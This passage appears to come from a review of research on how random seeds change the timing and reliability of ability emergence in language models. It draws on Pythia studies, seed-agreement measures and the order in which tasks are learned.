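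A change in probability also doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. In the *PolyPythias* runs, average accuracy was similar across seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. In the task with Mary and John, Dahiya and Blondin compared only the two names, and Pythia-160M eventually scored almost 100 percent. Baherwani and colleagues required the right name to be the most likely of all tokens, and most runs of roughly that size lacked the ability by that standard.

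Differences between tasks probably matter more. Michaelov and colleagues explained up to 98 percent of the variation in word probabilities using how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. None of these requires the model to pick out a particular token from far back in the text.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predictions differed between Pythia runs. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning word frequencies, then diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest hardly did. The runs ended up with similar predictions for common words but much less similar ones for rare words. A correlation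 over all tokens can therefore be high even if runs differ greatly on the rare predictions that depend on a sparse pattern.

Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments suggest the same. The orders in which runs on two different training mixtures learned examples had a correlation of 0.87, though the order varied more among examples learned late. The comparison included only examples that both runs learned within the period observed, so it excluded those that only one run learned, where the split found by Zhao and colleagues would appear.

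Model size may also contribute. Wang and colleagues followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters over training, while Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models had at most 410 million, and results vary less across seeds in larger models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues found similar timing in small models. Baherwani and colleagues also tested only simple abilities, so it is still unclear whether luck matters as much for complex skills in large models.

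Van der Wal and colleagues studied the same family of models as Baherwani and colleagues, but concluded that core functions emerge at a consistent stage of training regardless of model size or seed. They based this partly on earlier studies in which several such functions emerged between 2 and 10 billion training tokens, a range wide enough that one run could learn a function after five times as many tokens as another. Baherwani and colleagues also found that, within a single run, different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would hide some of the variation.

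The order in which models learn tasks is more stable than the exact timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) covers six model sizes with three seeds each. The point at which models learned hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but in every case they learned easy tasks early and hard ones late. All these results most likely mean that the data and a task's difficulty set a rough order, and the seed moves each ability earlier or later within it. For a model barely large enough to learn an ability, the seed can also determine whether the ability appears at all.
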